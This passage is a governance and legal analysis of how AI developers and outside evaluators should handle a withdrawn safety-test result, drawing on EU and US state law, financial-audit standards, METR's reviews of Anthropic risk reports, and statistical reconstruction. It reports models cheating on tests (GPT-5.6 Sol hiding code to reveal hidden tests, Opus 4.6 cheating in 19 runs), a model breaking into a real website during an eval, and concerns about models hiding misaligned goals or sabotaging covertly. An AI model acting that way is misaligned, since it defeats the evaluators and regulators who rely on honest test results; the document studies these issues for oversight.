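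The exception will not cover new statements. If a salesperson cites the 4% score next week to reassure a bank about catastrophic cyber risk, the developer can no longer claim good faith, because it knows about the fault. It is harder to say whether leaving the old system card online, unchanged, counts as making a statement. The laws forbid a developer to "make" a misleading statement, and a developer could argue that it made this one only once, on the day of publication. A court might disagree, because the developer controls the page and people read it every day. Adding a note to the card would cost far less than litigating the question.

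**Changes to the framework.** Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This limits a developer's ability to avoid the consequences of a withdrawal by lowering its own standard. Model M, for example, would pass again on E2 and E3 alone if the developer lowered its required confidence from 95% to 85%. If the framework includes the 95% standard, the developer would have to publish and justify that change.

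**Internal use.** Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. If the developer's engineers use Model M and the developer reassesses that risk without E1, the next summary should include the revised assessment.

The state penalties are small compared with the EU's. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's ban on misleading statements also covers smaller developers, but the clause that sets these penalties names only large ones. Private citizens have no right to sue under the New York act.

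A federal law could change these disclosure requirements, so anyone relying on the state rules should first check whether Congress has passed one. New York has partly prepared for this by letting its office designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's. Developers could then comply by following the federal rules and sending the state copies of their reports.

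### How long to keep the records

A developer that amends its documents after a withdrawal may have to keep the old versions. The code requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, with the results, for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market, and to keep information about serious incidents for at least five years. New York and California have a narrower rule, which requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years.

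None of these rules expressly requires the developer to keep every transcript. A company could keep a description of E1 for ten years but delete the runs, and no one could then find out what went wrong. It would also be unable to comply if the AI Office asked for many random samples from the evaluation, as the Office may ask of a signatory. According to the code's recitals, information about an incident may be lost or overwritten before anyone realises its importance, and the same is true of a faulty test. Ten years is a sensible period for keeping the whole run record, including the version of the documentation that turned out to be wrong.

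### What the companies have promised

A developer's published framework can create duties that the statute does not. New York's attorney general will be able to seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to comply with its framework. If Model M's developer promised there to reassess a model whenever a test proves faulty, it must do so. The act requires a framework to explain how the developer reviews its assessments before deployment and what prompts updates to the framework, but it lets the developer decide whether to include a procedure for assessments that prove faulty after release.

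The precautions Anthropic and OpenAI have taken so far are mostly about how people may use a model, and less about whom the company tells. A framework is more useful to outsiders if it states who decides that a result no longer counts, how long the company has to reassess the model, and whom it will notify.

Companies can also weaken these promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes a July 2026 report in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems neared specified danger thresholds. The institute has long argued for aggressive action, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, so they were likely to grade strictly.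 But a change in a published commitment is fairly easy to verify. The state laws would penalize a company for breaking the weaker promise but not for replacing the stronger one, provided it published the change and its reasons on time.

### Investors and customers

Older laws against misleading people also apply, and they cover more than catastrophic risk. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising, and it expects a company to have a reasonable basis for any factual claim about a product. If a developer advertises that "independent and internal tests show Model M cannot hack a network", it loses half of that basis when it withdraws E1, even if the model can't hack a network.

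Securities law forbids false statements and half-truths that would matter to someone buying or selling shares, including shares in private companies. Silence alone is usually lawful, but telling investors "Model M passed all its safety tests" after withdrawing E1 could be a false statement or a half-truth. Several courts have also recognised a duty to correct a statement that the company later learns was untrue when made. A developer that is raising money should therefore have its lawyers review the withdrawal before the next meeting with investors.

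### What Model M's developer should do

The table assumes that the RAISE Act is in force. "Clearly required" includes commitments that the developer accepted by signing the EU code.

| Step | Basis | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark E1 as withdrawn in the technical documentation | AI Act, Article 53 | None stated | Clearly required |
| Answer any Commission request with the current facts | AI Act, Article 91 | Set in the request | Clearly required |
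| Stop citing E1 as evidence of safety | State AI laws; consumer and securities law | At once | Clearly required |
| Reassess the risk and update the Model Report | Code, Measures 1.2 and 7.6 | A reasonable time | Clearly required |
| Send the updated report to the AI Office | Code, Measure 7.7 | Five business days after approval | Clearly required |
| Tell businesses that build on Model M | AI Act, Article 53 | None stated | Clear if they received the old claim; otherwise arguable |
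| Add a note to the published system card | State bans on misleading statements | None stated | Arguable |
| Publish an updated summary of the Model Report | Code, Measure 10.2 | None stated | Arguable |
| Notify the AI Office before the reassessment is finished | None | First week | Voluntary |
| Notify the Californian and New York offices | None, unless there was an incident | First week | Voluntary |
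| Tell other customers and developers that use Model M's results as a baseline | None | First week | Voluntary |

A developer could meet every clear requirement and still leave regulators and most customers uninformed for two months. It should also take the voluntary steps, which would get the news out quickly. It should first tell the people who might act differently if they knew, such as the vetted customers who can still let Model M run commands on other machines.

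### Objections from developers

Lawyers' first objection is likely to be confidentiality, since a notice might reveal how the developer builds its tests, or a weakness that a competitor could mention to customers. The AI Act addresses much of this concern by requiring the Commission to keep trade secrets in the documentation confidential. New York's protection is less complete. The state legislature exempted incident reports and assessments of internal use from the freedom-of-information law, but a voluntary notice about E1 might be neither. Before sending details, the developer should ask the office how it will treat the notice. The developer can also leave out the test's design and still report that a software fault made 50 of 200 tasks unsolvable, which reveals no trade secret.

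The security objection is weak for E1 but can be strong elsewhere. If a developer withdraws a test of its safeguards because somebody has found a way past them, a public notice explaining the method would help attackers until the developer fixes the problem. The developer can tell the regulator everything immediately, tell the public only that the result no longer counts, and add the details after the fix. New York's redaction rules could be a suitable standard. They allow a developer to redact published documents to protect public safety or its own cybersecurity, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns permit.

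Developers may also fear that a notice will be taken as an admission of wrongdoing. Under the EU code's recitals, reporting a serious incident is not such an admission, but this applies only to incidents and does not bind American courts. A plaintiff could quote the notice, but an internal email showing that the company knew about E1's fault in March and told nobody until June would help the plaintiff far more. A prompt notice is also good evidence of the good faith on which the state exceptions depend.

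The best objection is that regulators would receive too many trivial notices. Test suites often contain small errors. If one of E1's 200 tasks had been broken, the score would have been 8 out of 199, still 4.0%, and a notice about it would waste everyone's time. Regulators also have limited capacity. The lead drafters of the EU code urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years.

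This is a reason to set a threshold for notices. A developer could send one whenever a withdrawal takes a claim below its preset standard, changes how people may use the model, or affects a result that another safety case relies on. It would record smaller faults in a log that the regulator can request. If 15 companies each crossed that threshold once a month, the AI Office would receive 180 short notices a year, or three to four a week. Companies would have some discretion over what to report, and some would abuse it, but the regulator could use the log to check their judgement afterwards.

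## What outside evaluators must do when their result fails

An outside evaluator built E2, the simulated network that Model M failed to take over in 10 attempts. Model M's developer has asked this evaluator whether E2 ran on the software image that lacked a tool. Suppose the records show that it did. The developer's confidence in its claim then falls from 88.9% to 75%, and the evaluator can no longer defend a finding that appears in a public safety case. A contract the evaluator signed before the test largely determines what it can do about this.

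### What the evaluator depends on

An evaluator may find a fault before the developer does, because it runs the test environment and keeps the logs. OpenAI (2026) gave two examples in a post on 4 August. On 28 July, three days into a cybersecurity evaluation, AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers. AISI stopped the related tests and told OpenAI on 3 August what the OpenAI model had done. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, reported on 29 July that a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly isolated environment to the internet. One of Irregular's fictional targets happened to share its name with a real domain, and the model broke into the real website.

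OpenAI's post explains how the evaluators contained the incidents, but not whether any scores from those runs still count. At least some are doubtful, because breaking into the wrong website does not solve the intended challenge.

Irregular also reported related incidents involving other companies' models in the same environment. Similarly, if E2's evaluator had used its faulty image for several clients, it should tell all of them. It can discuss each client's results without naming the others.

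Access can matter more to an evaluator than money. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and let it use them for free. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, points out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies provide this access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks.

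An outside evaluator depends even more on the developer after a result fails. E2's evaluator can't repeat its test without access to Model M, so a developer that resents the withdrawal could refuse access and prevent the evaluator from replacing the result.

### Who stops relying on the result

In the simplest case, the evaluator withdraws its own result and the developer accepts this. METR came close in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that a model completes half the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating, and that METR considered none of the values reliable. METR published this warning with the figures,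 so it did not withdraw a result. But the case shows that an evaluator can publicly call its own measurement unreliable even when, as METR (2026) disclosed, the developer's communications and legal team must approve the post.

When the developer drops the result first, E2's evaluator should ask why. If the reason is a real fault, the evaluator should withdraw the result for everyone else who uses it. If the evaluator thinks the test was sound, it should be free to defend the test in public. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss an unwelcome outside finding by calling the test broken.

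The hardest situation is when the developer keeps citing E2 after the evaluator has objected. Customers then see an independent organisation's name beside a result that the organisation no longer believes. The evaluator needs the right to announce that it no longer stands behind the result. This right is much narrower than a right to publish everything it knows. Saying "We no longer stand behind our test of Model M" reveals no trade secret, though a strict confidentiality agreement could forbid even that.

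### What the agreements allow

METR's terms have improved much since its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude, which it published in March 2023. METR later said that nobody should call that work an audit. Confidentiality agreements covered all of it, and METR had no right or responsibility to disclose its findings outside the companies. It also had no access to the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI deployed.

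By October 2025, METR could publish a detailed critique of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic checked the text for confidential information before publication and changed nothing. For two more reviews in 2026, Anthropic again checked for sensitive material but also held a general veto over publication. METR says the veto exists because the process is still a pilot, and hopes to remove it. In response to the 2026 checks, METR reworded only one minor point, about how Anthropic had trained the model.

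This record is only partly reassuring, because published reviews are a poor guide to how companies use a veto. Nobody can read the reviews that were blocked. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, throughout both reviews, that it was conducting them, so people would have known to ask if one had never appeared. Any evaluator that has to accept a veto should at least insist on the same permission.

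Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is better on this point, since OpenAI can't ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. AISI, a government body, published its own account of the July incidents. OpenAI's post does not set out its terms with AISI, so it doesn't show whether a developer could delay or block such an account.

None of these published terms covers what happens if the evaluator's own result later fails. METR's terms come closest, because METR (2026) promised to update its review of an Anthropic report if Anthropic's public revisions materially affected METR's opinions. That promise does not cover a fault that METR finds in its own work, and METR's accounts of the agreements mention no duty on Anthropic to stop citing a review that METR has withdrawn.

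### How METR judged Anthropic's evidence

METR's reviews are the best public examples of an outsider working through a developer's safety argument claim by claim. METR rates each major claim on whether the developer has presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with the claim, even if for different reasons. Because METR rates its agreement separately from the quality of the argument, it can conclude that a claim is probably true even though the developer has not shown it.

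METR reached that conclusion in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of the autonomy tests were too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

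Five of the 16 participants first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

The survey's bigger weakness was that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%", so all 16 could have picked it while putting the chance at 40%. METR also thought the survey's title and wording might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research.

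METR published two reviews, one of the original report and one that assumed Anthropic would correct the survey result, and it recommends the first to readers. This is a good way to handle a correction, because if METR had published only the second, readers would not have known that an outsider had to point out the error.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) includes a case closer to E1. Anthropic's report concerned sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6 on SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported.

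METR responded by worrying slightly less about the model's ability to hide its actions and slightly more about undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments. Developers could easily miss the second inference, because a fault that makes a result too cautious is good news about that result. But the fault is also evidence about how carefully the developer checks its tests. Model M's developer should therefore trust its other internal tests a little less after E1, even if none of them used the faulty image.

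METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, but it was uncertain about one of the four main supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR suspected that the model could recognise artificial scenarios. It said it was more confident overall because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which was evidence from outside Anthropic's argument.

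### What METR could not see

Much of the judgement in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rests on what Anthropic told METR. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, though it could not publish the answers. It wanted to compare them with the views of employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much additional effective computing power had gone into the newer models.

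In one of its checklist answers, Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model may learn to leave out reasoning its trainers dislike. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that the first answer was dishonest, so an evaluator can't rely on a developer's sincerity to catch this kind of mistake.

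In 2026 METR read only summaries of the conversations in which the five employees changed or clarified their survey answers. It also marked several objections as resolved by private correspondence. For example, it had questioned why Opus 4.6 refused AI safety research requests less often than earlier models did, and dropped the objection after Anthropic explained the cause in confidence. Readers have to trust METR's judgment that the explanation was good.

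METR also acknowledges limits in its own evidence. It found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks and five for the earlier Opus 4.5, but it used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. If an error were found in those checks, METR would be in the same position as E2's evaluator.

In the 2025 review, METR recommended that Anthropic specify which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence proved incorrect. Doing the same would have saved Model M's developer some trouble. Outside reviewers can press a developer to do this only if somebody asks them to review the report. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not done so.

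### How financial auditors handle the problem

Financial auditors have detailed rules for what to do when they learn that a report they signed may be wrong. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US public companies. Its standard *AS 2905* applies when an auditor learns of facts that may have existed at the date of its report and might have changed what it reported. The auditor has no duty to keep looking for such facts, but must act on information that comes to its attention.

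| Step | The auditor's duty | The equivalent for E2 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Establish whether the information is reliable and was true at the report date, and ask the client to cooperate | Check which image the simulated network used, and ask the developer exactly what was missing |
| Judge importance | Decide whether the report would have been different and whether people who rely on it would care | Decide whether 0 out of 10 would still have counted as support, and find out who cites it |
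| Seek disclosure | Advise the client to tell those who rely on the report | Ask the developer to tell customers, regulators and anyone who uses E2 as a baseline |
| Verify | Take whatever steps are necessary to be satisfied that the client has done so | Read the amended system card and ask to see the notices |
| Escalate | If the client refuses, tell every board member, then tell the client, its regulators and known users not to rely on the report | Tell the developer's board, then ask the developer to remove the evaluator's name and warn regulators and known users |

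The kind of disclosure depends on how quickly the client can work out the effect of the new facts. If it can do so promptly, it issues revised accounts. If the next accounts are almost due, it can explain the revision there. If the investigation will take a long time, the client should tell people at once not to rely on the accounts and to expect a revised version. E2's evaluator would need weeks to repeat its test, so by this rule Model M's developer should give notice now instead of waiting for the new result.

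An auditor that has to warn people itself should keep to precise facts and avoid commenting on anyone's motives. If the client has refused to cooperate, the auditor need not describe the new information in detail. It can say that it has learned of information the client has not helped to substantiate, and that nobody should rely on the audit report if that information is true. But it may do this only if it believes the accounts are likely to be misleading. An AI evaluator that can't publish confidential details could use almost the same wording.

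The PCAOB's *AI 22* ("AI" here stands for "auditing interpretation") confirms that an auditor's duty to investigate continues after the auditor resigns or is dismissed. The same rule would suit AI evaluators, whose results may stay in a safety case for years after a contract of a few weeks ends.

### When the fault is in the auditor's own work

AS 2905 mainly covers facts about the client. The fault in E2 is in the evaluator's own work, and auditors have a separate standard for faults of that kind. The older version of PCAOB's *AS 2901* covers a situation very similar to a withdrawn result, in which an auditor discovers that it omitted a necessary procedure but nothing indicates that the accounts are wrong.

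A stricter and simpler version of PCAOB's *AS 2901* is due to take effect on 15 December 2026. Under it, an auditor that did not have enough evidence for its opinion must obtain more. If it can't, it must follow the disclosure steps in AS 2905 to prevent people from relying on its report. The standard applies unless it is probable that nobody is relying on the report, and its presence in the company's latest filing normally shows that somebody is. By the same reasoning, E2's evaluator should assume that people rely on E2 if it is still in Model M's current system card.

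This rule would also give developers a good reason to grant access. E2's evaluator would first ask to run the simulated network again with the right tools. If the developer refused, the evaluator could not repair its evidence and would have to announce that the result no longer counts. At present, the developer may gain by refusing.

### The company's own notice

A US public company must also report any decision that its past accounts should no longer be relied upon. It does so under Item 4.02 of Form 8-K, the form for reporting important events between regular reports. Under staff guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which PwC (2008) reproduces, mentioning the decision in the next periodic report is not sufficient.

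The standard deadline for filing a Form 8-K is four business days. WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2017) counts from the first business day after the event, so a company that decides on a Monday must file by Friday. Item 4.02 has separate parts for a company that concludes on its own that its past financial statements should no longer be relied on and for one that hears this from its auditor. According to the SEC, a company that has already reported the problem and acted to prevent reliance need not file again when its auditor agrees.

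If a similar rule covered safety cases, Model M's developer would have told the public about E1 within a week. Under the EU's code of practice, the AI Office might not hear of it until the eleventh week.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Auditors check accounts against agreed accounting principles, which helps them decide whether a new fact would have changed their report. AI evaluators have no agreed standard for how much evidence a safety claim needs. METR calls a problem critical if it would make METR significantly disagree with a report's key conclusion, but this depends on what else METR knows. Without outside evidence about Opus 4.6, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information and, if the answers were inadequate, rated some of the survey's problems as critical.

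An evaluator can partly solve this by setting its own standard before the test. E2's evaluator could have said it would count ten failures as support only if a capable model had less than a 30% chance of failing all ten. That chance was 24% with a working image but is 64% with the faulty one, so E2 would clearly fail the standard and nobody would need to argue about whether the fault is important.

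The difference in legal force is harder to fix. US law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, and the PCAOB can discipline an auditor that ignores its standards. Clients pay auditors, so auditors have a conflict of interest too, but a client that dislikes its auditor must still find another one. A developer can often do without an outside evaluator. No licensing body would punish E2's evaluator for staying quiet, but the developer could end its access if it spoke up.

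Evaluators also have trouble knowing whom to warn. Auditors have a similar problem because they can't identify most investors, and AS 2905 says that notifying a regulator will often be the only practicable course. An evaluator may not know of anyone besides the developer who relies on E2. If the developer has signed the EU's code, the evaluator could notify the AI Office, but the office has no duty to pass the warning on to a hospital that bought Model M. A public statement would reach more people, which is another reason the right to dissociate matters.

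### What to put in the contract

Since no standard gives evaluators these rights, they have to negotiate them before the test, when the developer still wants something from them. The contract should let the evaluator publicly withdraw a result at any time without the developer's approval. It should require the developer to stop citing the result within, say, four business days of being notified, and to provide enough access to repeat the test. Each side should have to tell the other promptly about any fault that could affect the result. The evaluator should also be free to speak to regulators in confidence.

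A developer could reasonably worry that the evaluator will make a mistake. If E2's evaluator misread its records and announced a fault that did not exist, customers would lose confidence in Model M. AS 2905 reduces this danger because it requires the auditor to investigate first and keep to the facts. The contract could also give the developer a few days to point out errors, as long as the developer can't block the announcement.

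The stronger objection is that developers may respond to such terms by sharing less. METR might not have seen Anthropic's unredacted reports and private data without agreements that gave Anthropic a veto, and an evaluator that is free to publish but has nothing to examine is of little use. But this is mainly an argument for keeping technical details confidential. A one-sentence withdrawal reveals no secrets, so an evaluator that has to give up some of these terms should keep the right to publish one.

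If the evaluator has signed a contract without any of them, it can put its objection in writing to the developer's board and ask permission to publish a single sentence. It should consult a lawyer before contacting a regulator, as AS 2905 advises auditors to do before similar steps. If the developer still refuses, the evaluator can decline to be named in future documents.

### New laws on AI auditors

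State law, including Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 and SB 813, may eventually supply some of what the contracts lack. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, and SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify AI models. Legislators often rewrite bills heavily, so an auditor should check the current text and status of all three before relying on them.

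Enrolment or certification alone would not make an auditor reopen a finding. An auditor should look for an explicit duty to revise or revoke a finding that proves unsound, a deadline for doing so, and a clause that overrides confidentiality agreements. Annual audits alone could leave a faulty finding in place for most of a year. A power to revoke a certificate when a model proves unsafe might not help, because the fault in E2 does not show that Model M is unsafe.

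The Associated Press reported that the voluntary accord six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 also provides for an external auditor. The accord is not legally enforceable, so if a client kept citing a withdrawn finding, the auditor would still have to rely on its contract with that client.

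## Rebuilding the result from existing records

E2's evaluator has confirmed that its simulated network ran on the faulty image, so Model M's developer is down to 75% confidence and needs 95%. Because new tests will take weeks, the developer should first find out how much of E1 it can reconstruct, which means recovering a usable result from existing run records without running the model again.

Reconstruction works only if the model showed the relevant ability or behaviour during the test and somebody stored what it did. If a grader marked a correct answer as wrong, the answer is still in the transcript and a better grader can find it. Model M had no chance to show whether it could solve E1's 50 broken tasks, so there is nothing to regrade.

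### Which faults the records can repair

| Fault | Can records restore the result? | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported number | Usually | Scores for every task and run, including unpublished runs; the rules for excluding and averaging them |
| Faulty grader | Usually | The model's full answers; the answer key or rubric; the grader's version, prompt and decisions |
| Mistake in the statistics | Usually | The result of every attempt; the analysis code |
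| Unsolvable tasks | Only as a range | The task list; installation logs; the outcome of running a known solution through each task |
| Cheating by the model | Only under a stated scoring rule | Full transcripts; the instructions the model received |
| Wrong model version | Rarely | Exact model identifiers; results from both versions on the same tasks |
| Weak effort to draw out ability | No | Prompts, tools and limits, which can expose the weakness but not cure it |
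| Missing transcripts | Only as far as the surviving scores allow | Backups, or an outside evaluator's copies |

Grading faults can be large. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a scoring bug in METR's HCAST software tasks that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, the grader accepted too narrow a range of answers and understated another model's performance by 17%. Evaluators can repair both faults by regrading the models' answers, if those answers were kept.

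At the other extreme are tests that made too little effort to draw out the model's ability. Kirgis and colleagues report that AI agents keep getting better at cybersecurity tasks as testers increase the amount of text they can use by several orders of magnitude. If a tester stopped Model M after a small text budget, nobody can tell from the transcript what the model would have done next.

If a model refuses a task, such as hacking, most graders record a failure. A developer who finds the refusal in the transcript can stop counting the result as evidence of inability, but still won't know whether the model could have done the task.

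### What reporting standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Its creators think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. Several of the criteria would help with a reconstruction. A report must give the number of tasks and runs, and describe the scoring method, any AI grader, the model versions, the active safeguards, and the prompts and tools. For full credit, it must also explain how the developer chose the tasks if they are only part of a longer test.

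STREAM suggests a partial remedy for testing the wrong version. For full credit, a developer that tested only an earlier version must estimate how that version's capabilities differ from those of the released one. McCaslin and colleagues concede that there is no established method for this. The difference can also go in a surprising direction. In an OpenAI model card they cite, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them on two chemical and biological tests.

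STREAM covers what a developer publishes, and none of its criteria requires the developer to keep transcripts. A developer could meet all 28 criteria, delete its transcripts, and then be unable to correct a simple grading error.

Later standards come closer. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes run logging in its framework. The paper also applies its system to about 100,000 published results and reports that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template. Where a developer and an outsider had reported the same result, the developers had provided none of these details and the outsiders 16.6%. The developers may keep the details on file without publishing them, but an outsider would still be unable to check a reconstruction.

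*Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common format for storing test results. Each record lists who ran the test, the model, the settings, and how they computed the score. Rebuilding a result depends on the model's output for each task, but a record includes those outputs only if they are available.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) has the most practical list of what to record. It includes how the software extracted an answer from the model's text, how it scored the answer, how much error it tolerated, which attempts it excluded, and how it calculated the average and the margin of error. For an AI grader, the record should include the exact model, its prompt and its settings. The paper recommends that developers store all this with the model's raw output, because a correctly run test can still produce a different score if the scoring software changes.

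E1's developer would also have needed a log of which tools installed successfully for each task. With that log, identifying the 50 broken tasks takes minutes. Otherwise someone has to search 200 transcripts for error messages, and will miss any broken task in which Model M never tried to use the missing tool.

### A repair that needed no new runs

METR repaired its time-horizon estimates in March 2026 from data it already had. To estimate a horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on about 230 tasks. The curve gives the probability of success as

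1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a skilled human, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

METR meant to choose the h and β that best fitted the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the software also penalised large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. Strong models succeed at most of the tasks, so few results determine the far end of their curves. The shallower curves fell to 50% at longer task lengths, which made these models' horizons too long. METR removed the penalty's effect on 3 March, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

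This correction shortened strong models' 50% horizons, which would have strengthened an inability argument that cited them. It would have weakened an argument that cited 80% horizons (the length of task a model completes four times out of five), because the same mistake had generally made those too short. A developer therefore needs to check which number its safety case uses before calling a correction conservative.

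METR then refitted the same data in other reasonable ways. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. In one experiment, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though it now had more successes, because without those few careless failures the fitted curve could be steeper and drop to 50% at a shorter task length.

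METR also tried leaving out the publicly available tasks, which a model might have seen in training. This cut the time horizon of Opus 4.6 from just under 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a few research-engineering tasks on which it had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

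METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. None of its tasks takes a human more than 30 hours, so better statistics can correct the curve but can't supply results for longer tasks.

### Dropping the fifty broken tasks

The obvious way to reconstruct E1 is to drop the 50 broken tasks and rescore the rest. Model M solved 8 of the remaining 150, or 5.3%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 2.7% to 10.2%. The developer required an upper end below 10%, so Model M narrowly fails. It would have passed with 7 successes.

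Applying the interval to the full suite also assumes that the 50 missing tasks are similar to the 150 working ones, which is probably false. The interval accounts only for chance in how Model M did on the 150. The other 50 broke because they needed a particular tool, and tasks that need the same tool probably test similar skills. If the tool scans networks for open connections, the 150 working tasks may include hardly any network scanning, which is a large part of attacking a company network.

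A safer approach is to assume nothing about the broken tasks. Model M's score on a working suite could then be anywhere from 4%, if it could have solved none of them, to 29%, if it could have solved them all. This range is much wider than the Wilson interval, but it doesn't depend on a guess about tasks that Model M never had a fair chance to attempt. (It leaves out ordinary sampling error. Taking the lower Wilson limit for 4% and the upper one for 29% widens it to between 2.0% and 35.6%.)

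The pessimistic end of this range assumes that Model M would solve every broken task, which is very unlikely for a model that solves 5% of the working ones. But the preset rule allows at most 11 solved tasks out of 200, so Model M would fail if it solved 4 or more of the 50 broken tasks. Even if its true success rate on those tasks were 5.3%, the same as on the working tasks, it would have about a 28% chance of failing. At twice that rate, it would probably solve about 5 and fail.

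The developer may be able to narrow the range with evidence. Suppose the transcripts show that Model M failed 20 of the broken tasks for reasons unrelated to the tool. The maximum score then falls to 38 out of 200, or 19%, which is still too high. To pass, the developer would have to show that Model M would have failed at least 47 of the 50 broken tasks even with a working tool. The developer would also have to judge carefully which failures were unrelated, because the model may have found at the start that the tool was missing and taken a worse approach.

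Old results from another model might help too. Suppose an earlier model attempted the whole suite before the tool went missing, and solved 10 of these 150 tasks (6.7%) and 4 of these 50 (8%). The similar rates suggest that the two groups are about equally hard. But one more or one fewer success among the 50 would change the second rate by two percentage points, and Model M's strengths may differ from the earlier model's. This evidence makes 29% look less plausible, but it doesn't show that Model M would pass.

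Kirgis and colleagues show how much dropping faulty tasks can change a score. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, in which a model acts as an airline's customer-service agent. Nine tasks conflicted with the airline policy in the model's instructions, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks a model completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models.

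On average, the models consistently completed 10.4 of the 50 tasks, and 10 of those were among the 25 sound ones. Similarly, all of E1's successes were among the sound tasks. The new average describes customer service better than the old one did, but it covers only the kinds of request that remain.

The search started from tasks that almost every model failed, or on which stronger models did relatively badly. This is a sensible place to start, though it is better at finding faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. For an inability argument, this bias is cautious.

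### When the scoring rule decides the answer

METR faced a very similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often in METR's standard setup than any public model METR had tested. In some tasks, for example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal tests it was not supposed to see. METR had the transcripts and could identify the cheating it detected, but still had to decide how to count it. Its three options match the three ways of treating E1's broken tasks:

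| Treatment of the doubtful attempts | Model M on E1 | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 4.0% (95% interval 2.0 to 7.7%) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Drop them | 5.3% (2.7 to 10.2%) | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | 29% (23.2 to 35.6%) | Over 270 hours |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Dropping the doubtful attempts instead left it with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper limit reached 11,400 hours. Without a reliable figure, METR used OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models.

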